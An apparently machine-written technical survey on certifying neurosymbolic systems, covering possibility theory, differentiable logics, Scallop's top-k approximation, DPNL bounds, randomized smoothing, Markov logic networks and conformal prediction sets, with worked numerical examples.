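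Their system first converts softmax outputs into possibilities. In one example, a network gives an image probabilities of 0.9 for the digit 0 and 0.1 for the digit 1, which become possibilities of 1 and 0.1. We get these values if each class's possibility is the total probability of all classes no likelier than itself. Under this conversion, the probability of any event about the image lies between its necessity and its possibility, because the possibility of the likeliest class in the event already includes the probabilities of the event's other classes.

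This relationship can fail when the rules combine several images. Suppose a second image has probabilities of 0.2 for a 0 and 0.8 for a 1, so its possibilities are 0.2 and 1. The possibility of a pair of digits is the smaller of its two values. "Both 0" then has possibility 0.2 and "both 1" has 0.1, so "the same digit" has possibility 0.2 and "different digits" has necessity 0.8. But if the images are independent, the probability of different digits is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, which is less than the necessity that was supposed to be its lower bound.

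The chance of misreading at least one image grows with the number of images, whereas the maximum keeps only the largest single doubt. If each of ten images has a probability of 0.9 for its most likely digit, the necessity of the whole reading is still 0.9, but its probability under independence is about 0.35. A certified necessity of 0.9 would therefore be poor evidence of how often the system is right. This matters less for Baaj and Marquis, who use the degrees to rank answers. Their system draws no conclusion if several answers tie for the highest possibility.

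The theory also allows uncertain rules, whereas DeepProbLog puts all the uncertainty in the facts. For example, if the rule "if *p* then *q*" has certainty 0.5 and *p* is certain, then *q* has possibility 1 and necessity 0.5. Inference uses a matrix product with minimum and maximum in place of multiplication and addition, so it avoids the #P-hard weighted model count. Its outputs should also be easy to bound, since raising an input possibility never lowers an output possibility.

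### Rules as a training loss

Graded truth is especially useful in training. A *differentiable logic* turns a rule into a loss, a number that training is meant to reduce. Training adds this logical loss to the usual loss for wrong predictions. To make the rule hold throughout a perturbation set, an attack searches the set for the input with the highest logical loss, and the training step then reduces the loss at that input. Both steps follow the slope of the loss, so they depend on how the logic computes "and" and "or".

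Flinkow and colleagues find that existing logics often give poor slopes. In Gödel logic, the value of "*a* and *b*" depends only on the smaller of the two, so training gets no signal about the other. Daniele and van Krieken prove in *Gradient-Based Optimization on Gödel Logic as Discrete Local Search* (2025) that each step changes only one symbol, however long the formula is. Training can get stuck alternating between two assignments that both break the rule. In other fuzzy logics, and in DL2, an early logic designed for neural networks, the slope can vanish once the rule holds, which leaves the attack with no guidance towards nearby violations.

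DL2 comes with a theorem that a loss of exactly 0 means the rule holds. Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026) object in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* that the loss is never exactly 0 in practice. The theorem also doesn't explain why reducing the loss from 0.1 to 0.01 should help.

No logic can have every convenient property. Varnai and Dimarogonas proved in 2020 that an "and" cannot give both sides a training signal, be independent of grouping and make "*a* and *a*" equal to *a*, all at once. Their own logic, a version of signal temporal logic (STL), gives up independence of grouping. *Quantitative linear logic* (QLL) gives up the third property. Its values run from −∞ (true) to +∞ (false), "not *a*" is −*a*, and its main connectives are

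$$a \text{ and } b = \tfrac{1}{p}\log(e^{pa} + e^{pb}), \qquad a \text{ or } b = -\tfrac{1}{p}\log(e^{-pa} + e^{-pb})$$

The parameter *p* is the *hardness*. As it grows, "and" approaches the maximum and "or" approaches the minimum, so the more violated condition dominates an "and". For finite *p*, both sides always receive some signal. The drawback is that "*a* and *a*" exceeds *a* by (log 2)/*p*, or 0.139 when *p* is 5.

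Flinkow and colleagues trained small networks with several logics and then checked the plain, ungraded rule with Marabou, allowing 30 seconds per case. One rule required the correct digit to keep the highest score when any MNIST pixel changed by up to 0.2. These are averages over five training runs, with QLL at *p* = 5:

| Training logic | Accuracy | No violation found by an attack using the same logic | Verified |
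|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 97.5% | 94.7% | 0.0% |
| product | 97.6% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| DL2 | 97.1% | 70.4% | 10.4% |
| QLL | 96.1% | 67.7% | 46.0% |

The Gödel and product networks seemed the most robust under fuzzy attacks, but Marabou found a counterexample for nearly every image it checked. When the same networks were attacked using QLL's loss, only 0.3% of images survived. The fuzzy attacks had been too weak, so the networks had also been trained against weak attacks.

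QLL's advantage is less consistent than the paper suggests when it claims substantially higher rates on every constraint. The 46.0% has a standard deviation of 23 percentage points across runs. STL and QLL both verified 93.4% of images on a rule without any "and" or "or". On a rule that a network must never report two opposite faces of a die, the best settings of STL and QLL reached 82.4% and 82.9%, with only 68 test images. QLL did have a large lead on a rule about keeping clothing and footwear apart, verifying 87.2% at *p* = 5, compared with 31.0% for DL2. Flinkow and colleagues describe the experiments as purely demonstrative because the networks and rules are so small.

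### When a degree proves something

A differentiable logic can be useful for training without a theorem about what its degrees of truth imply, as long as a verifier checks the rule itself afterwards. If the verifier bounds the degree of truth instead, someone has to prove what that degree implies.

For QLL, Flinkow and colleagues prove that a value of 0 or less means the rule holds, but only at infinite hardness. At a hardness of *p* = 5, two false statements with values of 0.1 give an "or" of 0.1 − 0.139 = −0.039, which looks true. Requiring a value of at most −0.139 would fix this for a single "or". They acknowledge that they have no general bound relating a measured loss to whether the plain rule holds.

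Capucci and colleagues prove that, for rules without "for all" or "there exists", $e^{-\text{loss}}$ equals the degree to which the system satisfies the rule in their logic. This degree is not a probability, because it can exceed 1. For example, a loss of −1 gives about 2.72. They argue that yes-or-no satisfaction is the wrong standard, because two nearly identical networks can get opposite verdicts. This is a good reason to train with degrees, but a passenger still needs to know whether the car can break the rule.

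Gödel logic has a direct link to plain truth. Daniele and van Krieken prove that rounding the symbols to true or false and then applying ordinary logic gives the same answer as computing the Gödel value and rounding that. The result requires negation to be 1 − *a* and no symbol to be exactly 0.5. For the driving rules, the Gödel value is

$$\max(b,\; \min(a,\; 1-r,\; 1-c))$$

If a verifier proves that this value stays above 0.5, the rounded symbols obey the rules for every image in the perturbation set. The earlier image passed with a probability of 0.698 although its most likely symbols broke the rules. It fails this test because *b* and 1 − *r* are both 0.45. But the Gödel test certifies the rounded symbols without accounting for how uncertain they are, so it also passes the image with 0.9 for accelerating and 0.49 for each hazard. That image has a Gödel value of 0.51, even though the rules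 hold with a probability of only 0.334.

Two fuzzy log
ics together give a lower bound on a formula's probability if "not" applies only to single symbols and we use Łukasiewicz's "and" with Gödel's "or". Each operator gives the lower Fréchet bound, which is the lowest probability possible given the probabilities of its two parts. Lowering one part of the formula never raises the whole, so the result is at most the true probability, however the symbols depend on each other. For "brake, or no red light and no car in front", this gives max(*b*, 1 − *r* − *c*), which is the car's bound without the independence assumption.

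Daniele and van Krieken also connect Gödel logic to the weighted model count. They add independent random noise to each symbol's raw score before evaluating the formula. If the noise has a logistic distribution, the formula is true with exactly the probability that weighted model counting gives. Each trial evaluates the formula only once, so many trials can estimate that probability without compiling the rules.

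## Does a guarantee hold when inference is approximate?

Many systems estimate the probability because exact inference takes too long. Huang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Scallop*, gave DeepProbLog ten seconds per question on a set of questions about photographs, and it timed out on 69% of them. A certificate for a system that estimates could cover the exact probability, the estimate, or neither.

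A certificate for either the exact probability or the system's approximation of it carries over to the other only if we know how far apart the two can be. If they never differ by more than 0.02, then whenever either is above 0.52, the other is above 0.50. Some approximations have a known limit on their error, some err in only one direction, and some have no known limit.

### Keeping only the likeliest proofs

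Scallop is a language similar to DeepProbLog that saves time by dropping unlikely proofs. A *proof* is a minimal set of basic facts from which the query follows. In the burglar alarm program, Mary's call has two proofs. One is that she hears the alarm and there is an earthquake (probability 0.10), and the other is that she hears it and there is a burglary (0.05). After every "and" and every "or", Scallop keeps the *k* most probable proofs and drops the rest. It then computes the weighted model count of the remaining proofs. With *k* = 1, Mary's call gets a probability of 0.10 instead of 0.14.

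One of the questions about photographs had 2,619 proofs and took 14 minutes to answer, but with *k* = 3 there were 39 proofs and the answer took half a second.

If a program has no negation, Scallop's result is never higher than the exact probability, because the query is true whenever one of the kept proofs is. A guarantee that the result stays above 0.5 therefore also holds for the exact probability. A guarantee that the result stays below a limit doesn't carry over. Suppose ten pedestrians each have an independent probability of 0.03 of stepping into the road. With *k* = 3, Scallop computes the probability that at least one does as $1 - 0.97^3 = 0.087$, which is below a limit of 0.1. The exact probability is $1 - 0.97^{10} = 0.263$.

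Huang and colleagues prove that the error is at most the total probability of the dropped proofs. Here that is 7 × 0.03 = 0.21, so the exact probability could be as high as 0.297 and the claim would rightly fail. But we need to know the dropped proofs to compute this limit, and Scallop is fast because it avoids finding them all.

Negation reverses the direction of the error. Scallop gives a probability of 0.913 that *nobody* steps into the road, while the exact probability is 0.737. Negating a single network output, as in "no red light", causes no such error, because a single fact has only one proof, so Scallop drops nothing before negating it.

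With more complicated formulas, the approximate probability can be too low or too high. In the later *Scallop* paper (Li, Huang and Naik, 2023), the language handles negation by negating the kept proofs, rewriting the result as a list of proofs, and again keeping only the best *k*. Suppose a road is blocked if both of its lanes are closed, each with probability 0.6, or if a tree has fallen, with probability 0.3. With *k* = 1, Scallop keeps "both lanes closed". The negation, "at least one lane open", has two proofs with probability 0.4 each, and Scallop keeps one of them. Its answer for "not blocked" is therefore 0.4, which is below the exact 0.64 × 0.7 = 0.448. If a flood with probability 0.3 could also block the road, the exact value would drop to 0.314, but Scallop's answer would still be 0.4, which is too high.

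Scallop also has modes that need less computation because they don't keep proofs. One adds probabilities for "or", capping the sum at 1, and multiplies them for "and". It gives Mary's call a probability of 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.2) = 0.15, slightly above the exact 0.14. For the query that John and Mary both call, it gives 0.12 × 0.15 = 0.018, while the exact value is 0.056. The estimate is too low because both calls depend on the same alarm, and the mode multiplies in the alarm's probability twice. This mode gives neither a lower nor an upper bound, yet it had the best accuracy on two of the benchmark tasks that Li and colleagues tested.

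### Comparing answers by their best proofs

A margin test can fail even when every number in it is a valid lower bound. Take again two images that each show a 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. This is what Scallop would compute for each sum:

| Sum | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
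| 3 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

With one proof per sum, the system answers 0. With two, it has a tie between 1 and 2, and it needs three to get the right answer. Keeping only one proof doesn't affect a sum of 0, which has a single proof, but it removes almost two thirds of the probability of a sum of 2.

To certify the exact ranking, we have to allow for the missing probability. At *k* = 1, the five numbers add up to 0.58, so 0.42 is missing and could all belong to another sum. The leading sum would need to be ahead by more than 0.42, but it is ahead by only 0.04. A sum whose kept proofs have a probability above 0.5 is certain to rank first, however the missing probability is distributed.

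In Huang and colleagues' experiments, using a small *k* at test time had little effect on accuracy once the network was well trained. For sums of three digits, a network trained with *k* = 10 became about as accurate with one proof as with ten. They expect this result because a good network gives most of the probability to the correct reading, so one proof accounts for nearly all of it. But perturbations can make the network's outputs less certain, which spreads the probability over more proofs. Good accuracy on ordinary images is therefore weak evidence that the approximation is close throughout a perturbation set.

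Mutually exclusive facts can also make Scallop miss the best proof. Suppose an image is a 3 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4, and the query is whether the digit is odd and greater than 4. With *k* = 1, Scallop keeps only "it is a 3" as the proof for "odd". This conflicts with "it is a 5", the only proof for "greater than 4", so Scallop finds no proof for the query and returns 0 instead of 0.4. Huang and colleagues guarantee the *k* best proofs overall only for programs without mutually exclusive facts.

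### When a perturbation changes the proofs

The network's outputs determine which proofs Scallop keeps, so the set of kept proofs can change within the perturbation set. Take a program with three reasons to stop:

```
stop :- red_light.
stop :- pedestrian, at_crossing.
stop :- pedestrian, moving.
```

For one image, the outputs are 0.46 for a red light, 0.5 for a pedestrian, 0.9 for "at crossing" and 0.88 for "moving". The three proofs have probabilities 0.46, 0.45 and 0.44. With *k* = 2, Scallop keeps the two most probable and computes the probability of `stop` as 1 − 0.54 × 0.55 = 0.703.

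Now suppose a perturbation lowers the red-light output to 0.43 and leaves the rest unchanged. The red-light proof drops to third place, so Scallop keeps the two proofs about the pedestrian. These overlap heavily, and their combined probability is only 0.494. A car that stops when the computed probability is above 0.5 would stop for the original image and drive on for the perturbed one, even though the exact probability falls only from 0.727 to 0.712.

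A verifier that compiled the two proofs kept for the original image would miss this. Its circuit gives 0.687 for the perturbed image, so it would report that the probability of `stop` stays above 0.5. That is true of the exact probability, but the car uses an approximation. To cover what the car computes, the verifier would have to include the ranking of the proofs in its calculation or check every set of proofs that could rank highest. Or the designers could fix the proofs in advance for all images. This would be easy for `stop` but would work badly for digit sums, where the best proofs depend on the digits in the image.

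### Keeping account of what is unresolved

*DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) presents another way to avoid listing every proof. Its method, Dynamic Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning, assigns values to the symbols one at a time. After each assignment, it calls an *oracle*, a procedure that checks whether the values so far settle the query. The oracle returns "always" if the query is true whatever values the remaining symbols take, "never" if it is false whatever they take, and "undecided" otherwise. Only undecided cases need further splitting.

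The approximate version, ApproxDPNL, can stop at any time. It starts with a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1. Each "always" adds the probability of that case to the lower bound, and each "never" subtracts it from the upper bound. The table shows these steps for the driving rules, with outputs of 0.7 for braking, 0.3 for accelerating, 0.6 for a red light and 0.8 for a car in front.

| Values so far | Probability | Do the rules hold? | Bounds |
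|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | undecided | 0 to 1 |
| brake | 0.7 | always | 0.7 to 1 |
| accelerate | 0.3 | undecided | 0.7 to 1 |
| accelerate, red light | 0.18 | never | 0.7 to 0.82 |
| accelerate, no red light | 0.12 | undecided | 0.7 to 0.82 |
| accelerate, no red light, car | 0.096 | never | 0.7 to 0.724 |
| accelerate, no red light, no car | 0.024 | always | 0.724 to 0.724 |

The interval's width equals the probability of the unresolved cases. A system that only has to check whether the rules hold with probability above 0.5 could stop after the second row.

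Valentin and colleagues prove that the full search ends with the exact probability and that the bounds are correct at every step. The proof assumes that the oracle is right whenever it returns "always" or "never", and that it returns one of these once every symbol has a value. An oracle that often returns "undecided" slows the search but doesn't make its results wrong. The simplest oracle runs the ordinary program on the values assigned so far and returns "undecided" if the program tries to read a missing one. Engineers can also use a logic solver or write their own oracle, but a mistake in it could invalidate the bounds.

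They measured the reasoning time on sums of two handwritten numbers with several digits each. These are average seconds per training example:

| Digits per number | DPNL, exact | DPNL with a time limit | Scallop, top-*k* | DeepProbLog | A-NeSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.030 | 0.006 | 0.024 | 0.478 | 0.027 |
| 3 | 0.478 | 0.027 | 0.952 | timeout | 0.017 |
| 4 | 6.134 | 0.265 | timeout | timeout | 0.022 |
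| 8 | timeout | 1.945 | timeout | timeout | 0.014 |

For four-digit numbers, the time limit made reasoning 23 times faster and reduced accuracy only from 83.2% to 82.7%. With eight digits, accuracy averaged 72%, but with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points across runs. A-NeSI replaces the calculation with a neural network. It reached 70% with much less variation and was over a hundred times faster, but it gives no bounds.

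An answer based on valid bounds can still be wrong. Valentin and colleagues suggest using the midpoint of the interval as an estimate. If the search stops at 0.2 to 0.7, the midpoint is 0.45, although the exact probability might be 0.6. With a time limit, the width of the interval can also depend on how busy the computer is, so the same image could get different estimates on different days. A system can avoid both problems by searching until the whole interval lies on one side of 0.5. Its decision then always agrees with the exact probability, so a certificate for the exact probability also covers the decision.

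### Bounding the images and the search together

DPNL's guarantee covers one fixed input, and Valentin and colleagues don't extend it to a perturbation set. But the oracle's answers depend only on the rules, so they hold for every image. For example, braking satisfies the driving rules whatever the network outputs. This suggests a simple way to combine the two kinds of bound.

In the earlier verification example, the probability of braking is in [0.6, 0.9], accelerating in [0.1, 0.4] and a red light in [0.3, 0.4], and the car-in-front output is fixed at 0.1. For each case that the oracle has decided, we multiply the lowest probabilities of its values. For every image in the set, the sum of these products over the "always" cases is a lower bound on the probability that the rules hold, and 1 minus the sum over the "never" cases is an upper bound. After the fourth row of the search, the lower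 bound is 0.6 and the upper bound is 1 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.97, so the rules hold with a probability above 0.5 for every image, even though the search is unfinished.

If we complete the search, the bounds become 0.654 and 0.964. Interval arithmetic on the driving circuit gave 0.654 and 1.152 for the same ranges. The search's upper bound is tighter because it comes from the cases in which the rules fail, and it can never exceed 1. Both calculations assume that the red light and the car in front are independent.

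### Estimating the probability by sampling

A sampler picks a value for each symbol at random, using the network's probabilities, and runs the rules on the result. The share of runs in which the query is true estimates its probability. The estimate can be too high or too low, but for a fixed image we can limit the chance of a large error. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, the estimate is within ε of the exact probability with a confidence of at least 1 − δ if the number of runs is at least

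$$n = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

Sampling takes about 18,400 runs for an error of 0.01 with 95% confidence. Reducing the chance of a larger error to one in a million takes about 72,500. The number of runs doesn't depend on the number of symbols, so sampling can handle programs far too large to compile. Rare events need smaller errors, since an error of 0.01 is too large to check whether the probability of a collision is below 0.001. About 3,000 runs without a collision would support that bound with 95% confidence.

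The confidence level applies to one image chosen in advance, but a perturbation set contains infinitely many. If the sampler reuses the same random numbers every time, an attacker could look for an image on which those numbers give a bad estimate.

Some rules have a known worst case, so one calculation there is enough. For the driving rules, the worst case in the ranges above is 0.6 for braking (and so 0.4 for accelerating), 0.4 for a red light and 0.1 for a car in front. If 18,400 runs with these probabilities give an estimate of 0.816, the probability is at least 0.806 for every image in the set, with 95% confidence. For other rules, we might have to sample at many combinations of the ranges' endpoints.

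A certificate for the exact probability guarantees less when the deployed system estimates that probability by sampling. Suppose the verifier has proved that the exact probability is above 0.5, and for a particular image it is 0.51. A car that decides from 100 sampled runs would get an estimate of 0.5 or less about 46% of the time. At an exact probability of 0.6, this would still happen about 3% of the time. A guarantee about the car would have to include the number of runs and the chance of a wrong decision.

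### A network that imitates the calculation

*A-NeSI* trains a second neural network to predict which answers to expect from the symbol probabilities. To create the training data, a program generates a set of probabilities, samples symbols from them, and applies the rules to get the answer. After training, the network predicts answers without proofs or a circuit.

The paper describes this as approximate inference that doesn't change the semantics of probabilistic logic. The second network does learn to approximate the exact probability, but nothing limits how far its output may be from that probability for a particular image. The paper tests two ways of finding the sum of two 15-digit numbers. Reading the most likely digit in each image and adding the resulting numbers gave the right answer 75.9% of the time, while using the second network's prediction gave the right answer only 54.7% of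 the time. The digit reader was the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the second network.

Each of these two systems needs its own certificate. For the system that adds up the most likely digits, verifying that every predicted digit stays the same throughout the perturbation set is enough, and this is ordinary classifier verification. For the other system, a verifier would have to track the perturbation through both networks. Existing tools may be able to do this, since the second network for digit sums consists of standard layers. The result would show that the predicted answer is stable, but not that the exact probability supports it.

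Connecting the two would require a bound on the difference between the second network's output and the exact probability, for all symbol probabilities that the perturbation can produce. This is feasible when the rules have a small circuit, because the verifier can put the circuit and the network in one graph. But then the system could use the circuit instead of the second network.

The network's accuracy also depends on the invented probabilities in its training data. When that data contained only probabilities that the digit reader had produced during training, accuracy on 15-digit numbers dropped to almost 0, even with the most likely digits. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024), a thesis that includes this work, calls the need to choose a distribution for the invented probabilities a significant limitation. It also leaves open how accurate the method is on general weighted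 model counting problems. An unusual perturbation might produce symbol probabilities that were rare in training, and the average training error gives little information about the network's accuracy on those.

*A-NeSI* can add a *symbolic pruner*, which removes options that would break the rules. If the predicted sum of two digits is 13, for example, the pruner excludes 0 to 3 for the first digit, because no second digit could complete the sum. Once the system has picked a first digit, only one second digit remains. This guarantees that the digits offered as an explanation add up to the predicted sum, even if that sum is wrong. If the images show a 5 and a 9 but the network predicts 13, the explanation will still add up to 13.

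## What do certificates based on sampling and calibration data promise instead?

A certificate might read "with 99.9% confidence, the probability that the rules hold stays above 0.5 for every image in the perturbation set". The 0.5 is a limit on the query's probability, which the system computes from the network outputs. The 99.9% describes the method that produced the certificate, which has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a false one each time it is used. Interval propagation needs no confidence level because its bounds hold with certainty. Methods that rely on random samples or calibration data carry a small risk of error, but they can handle larger networks and perturbations, or support claims about how often the answers are correct.

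### A vote among noisy copies

Randomized smoothing certifies a classifier without analyzing its layers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight version of its guarantee. The procedure has four steps:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every pixel, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ (sigma).
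2. Run the classifier on every copy and count the votes for each class.
3. Output the class with the most votes. This voting system is the *smoothed classifier*.
4. Use the vote shares to compute a radius within which the winner cannot change.

If $p_A$ is the winner's true share of the votes and $p_B$ is the runner-up's, the radius is

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

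where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations, for example 0.9 into 1.28. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.64. It measures the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, not the largest change in any pixel.

The formula works because changing the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small, the old and new clouds overlap enough that the winning class keeps most of its votes. In the worst case, a shift of length *d* lowers its share to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - d/\sigma)$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a shift of 0.25 lowers a share of 0.9 to 0.78, and a shift of 0.64 lowers it to 0.5. This bound does not depend on how the classifier works, so the network can be very large. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that the system classifies correctly with a certificate for the stated radius. Cohen and colleagues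 reached 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that no other certified method could handle at the time.

The certificate needs a confidence level because we don't know the true vote shares. If all 10,000 copies get the same class, we can conclude with 99.9% confidence that $p_A$ is at least 0.9993. This gives a radius of about 3.2σ, the largest that 10,000 copies can certify at this confidence level. Across 500 certified images, we should expect at most 0.5 false certificates.

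The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains that smoothing replaces the original classifier with a new one. If engineers certify the smoothed classifier but install the original network in the car to save time, the certificate does not apply to the car. The smoothed classifier is slower because it decides by a vote over many network runs.

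*Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses this procedure to certify wrong answers, measuring how far around an attacked image the smoothed network keeps predicting the attacker's class.

### Adding weighted rules to smoothed detectors

In *Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) applied smoothing to a system with rules. The system's main task was to recognize twelve kinds of German road signs. They added thirteen detectors for attributes such as an octagonal border, and called all 25 outputs "sensors".

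A *Markov logic network* combines the sensors and gives each rule a weight instead of requiring it to hold. Breaking a rule of weight *w* makes a possible world $e^w$ times less likely relative to the others, so a weight of 3 makes it about twenty times less likely. Without any rules, each statement keeps its sensor's probability and the statements are independent.

Suppose the sensors output 0.4 for a stop sign and 0.95 for an octagon, and the rule "an octagonal sign is a stop sign" has weight 3:

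| Stop sign | Octagon | Sensors alone | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| yes | no | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| no | yes | 0.57 | 0.028 |
| no | no | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The last column adds up to 0.458, so the probability of a stop sign rises from 0.40 to 0.40 / 0.458 = 0.87.

To certify this number, Yang and colleagues first smooth each sensor by averaging its output over noisy copies of the image. If the image then changes by a length *d*, an average output *g* stays between $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(g) - d/\sigma)$ and $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(g) + d/\sigma)$. For σ = 0.5 and *d* = 0.125, the stop-sign output stays between 0.31 and 0.50 and the octagon output between 0.92 and 0.97. The probability of a stop sign is lowest, at 0.78, when both outputs are at their minimum. The system can therefore certify the stop sign even though the stop-sign sensor's output is at most 0.50.

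With more rules, the worst combination is harder to find. The probability is a fraction, and bounding its numerator and denominator separately gives a looser bound. In this example, the numerator is at least 0.31 and the denominator at most 0.56, which proves only that the probability is at least 0.55. Yang and colleagues take the logarithms of both parts and add the same term to each, a multiplier times the change in each sensor's output. The added terms cancel whenever both parts refer to the same image, so the bound is valid for any multiplier. A good multiplier makes both parts reach their extremes at the same sensor outputs, which recovers the bound of 0.78 here. Their algorithm tries many multipliers and keeps the best bound.

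The algorithm needs exact values for the numerator and denominator, and computing them is #P-hard in general. Yang and colleagues prove that checking the robustness of a Markov logic network is no easier. With 25 sensors, certifying one image took 5.4 seconds. All the sensor bounds must hold together, so for 99.9% confidence overall, each can have a failure probability of at most about 0.00004.

The table shows certified accuracy on the road signs, with the best of three noise levels for each entry:

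| Radius | Smoothing alone | With attributes and rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 90.8% | 96.0% |
| 0.25 | 88.4% | 91.0% |
| 0.50 | 73.2% | 75.5% |
| 1.00 | 61.7% | 62.5% |

The gain is about five percentage points at the smallest radius but less than one at the largest. Yang and colleagues also emphasize a larger gain at a noise of 0.12 and a radius of 0.50, where smoothing alone certifies nothing and the system with rules reaches 73.2%. In this case the rules mostly make up for a badly chosen noise level, since smoothing alone also reaches 73.2% if the noise is 0.50.

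### Smoothing the whole system

*CARE* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) avoids exact inference by training a graph network to approximate the Markov logic network. Each statement is a node, and edges connect statements that occur in the same rule. The largest system in the paper classifies fifty kinds of animals with 163 statements and 1,590 rules, such as "a raccoon is furry".

This approach smooths the whole system instead of bounding each sensor. Each noisy copy of the input goes through the sensors and the graph network, and the most common final answer becomes the output. Smoothing works for any classifier, so the certificate is valid however well the graph network approximates the Markov logic network. However, the certificate covers only the winning class, and exact inference in the Markov logic network might give a different one.

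Zhang and colleagues expect rules to help because an attacker has to fool several sensors at once while keeping their outputs consistent with the rules. But training the attribute sensors also uses extra labelled data, so the table includes a network trained on the same attribute labels without rules. For the PDF files, the radius is the number of changed features out of 3,514.

| Task | Radius | Best method without attribute labels | Attribute labels, no rules | CARE |
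|---|---|---|---|---|
| animals | 2.0 | 36.0% | 34.0% | 61.8% |
| handwritten-style words | 0.5 | 24.8% | 11.8% | 73.6% |
| road signs | 0.4 | 83.3% | 81.3% | 84.4% |
| malicious PDF files | 7 | 22.6% | 53.8% | 54.5% |

The advantage is large for animals and words, where many rules connect the statements. For PDF files, nearly all of the improvement over 22.6% can also be achieved without rules. The advantage also depends on the number of attributes. With only ten randomly chosen attribute sensors, certified accuracy on animals was 29.2% at a radius of 2.0, below the 36.0% of the best method without attribute sensors.

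A radius of 2.0 is large by the standards of interval propagation. An animal image has 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, so within that radius an attacker could change every input number by about 0.005, roughly fifty times the 0.0001 at which interval propagation verified 83% of the dashcam frames. The tasks and networks differ, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but it shows why people accept a vote and a confidence level.

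Later work has kept the reasoning over attributes but changed the guarantee. Chen and Zhao bound an average over images, so their guarantee doesn't cover any particular image. Other researchers use conformal prediction to certify a set of possible answers.

### Calibration and coverage

Conformal prediction requires a *calibration set* of labelled examples that the network was not trained on. Each example gets a *score* that measures how badly the network did on it, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct answer. The *prediction set* for a new image contains every answer whose score is no higher than a threshold, which is chosen from the calibration scores. If there are 99 calibration examples and we want the prediction set to contain the correct answer 90% of the time, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. In general, for *n* examples and an error rate of α, the threshold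 is the score with rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, counting from the smallest.

If the threshold is 0.85, the prediction set contains every answer with a probability of at least 0.15. In the earlier example with two images that each show a 0, 1 or 2, the sums from 0 to 4 had probabilities of 0.16, 0.24, 0.33, 0.18 and 0.09. The set would contain 0, 1, 2 and 3.

The guarantee requires the new example to be *exchangeable* with the calibration examples, meaning that every ordering of the hundred examples is equally likely. Then the score of the new example's correct answer is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it is among the 90 smallest with probability 0.9. This *coverage* holds for bad networks too, but their sets are larger.

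Coverage is an average over images, so it can be much lower in fog than the overall figure. If a fifth of the images are foggy, the sets could contain the correct answer for only half of the foggy images and all of the clear ones, and overall coverage would still be 90%.

### Coverage when an attacker changes the image

An attacked image isn't exchangeable with ordinary calibration images, so the standard coverage guarantee no longer applies. *COLEP* (2024) addresses this by combining conformal prediction with probabilistic circuits and worst-case perturbations. The circuits adjust the likelihood of each class using its relations to other concepts. For each class, *COLEP* then determines whether "yes", "no" or both remain plausible.

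*COLEP* also bounds how far each adjusted likelihood can move under a perturbation of size δ, and uses these bounds to build a set that remains valid under attack. Suppose the threshold requires a likelihood of at least 0.15 and the correct class gets only 0.10 on an attacked image. The original image must be within δ of the attacked one, so if the likelihood could be as high as 0.18 somewhere within that distance, the class stays in the set. Whenever the ordinary set for the original image contains the correct answer, the larger set for the attacked image does too, so its coverage is at least as high. Looser bounds make the set larger but don't reduce its coverage.

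### Sets that fit the rules

Separate prediction sets for the symbols and the final answer can contradict each other. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called COCOCO that reconciles them.

Suppose the prediction set for one image contains the digits 3 and 8, the set for another contains 5 and 6, and the set for their sum contains 8, 9 and 10. Of the four possible pairs, only 3+5 and 3+6 give a sum in the set, so COCOCO removes the other two. It also removes 10 from the set for the sum, because no remaining pair gives 10. Bortolotti and colleagues prove that one such pass is always enough and leaves the largest sets that are consistent with each other.

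If the sum's set contains the correct sum at least 90% of the time, and the digits' sets together contain every correct digit at least 90% of the time, then all the original sets contain the correct answers at least 80% of the time. When the rules are correct, the revision can't remove a correct answer in those cases, so the revised sets also contain the correct answers at least 80% of the time. This calculation doesn't require the symbols to be independent. But to keep the total error for *k* symbols at 10%, the standard version allows each symbol an error rate of only 10%/*k*, which makes the sets larger.

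They tested COCOCO with DeepProbLog on several tasks and compared it with an earlier method that revises only the labels. The table gives the average number of symbol combinations in the set and how often the set contained the correct one:

| Task | Combinations, earlier method | Combinations, COCOCO | Coverage, earlier method | Coverage, COCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chest X-rays | 5.3 | 2.9 | 91% | 83% |
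| photographs with visual attributes | 6.3 | 5.9 | 92% | 84% |
| restaurant reviews | 75.1 | 53.5 | 90% | 83% |
| digit sums | 100 | 12.1 | 100% | 90% |

Both methods produced the same sets for the final answers, with 87% to 90% coverage. COCOCO's symbol sets were smaller, but their coverage was seven to ten percentage points lower. A set of 53 combinations is probably still too large to help someone interpret a restaurant review.

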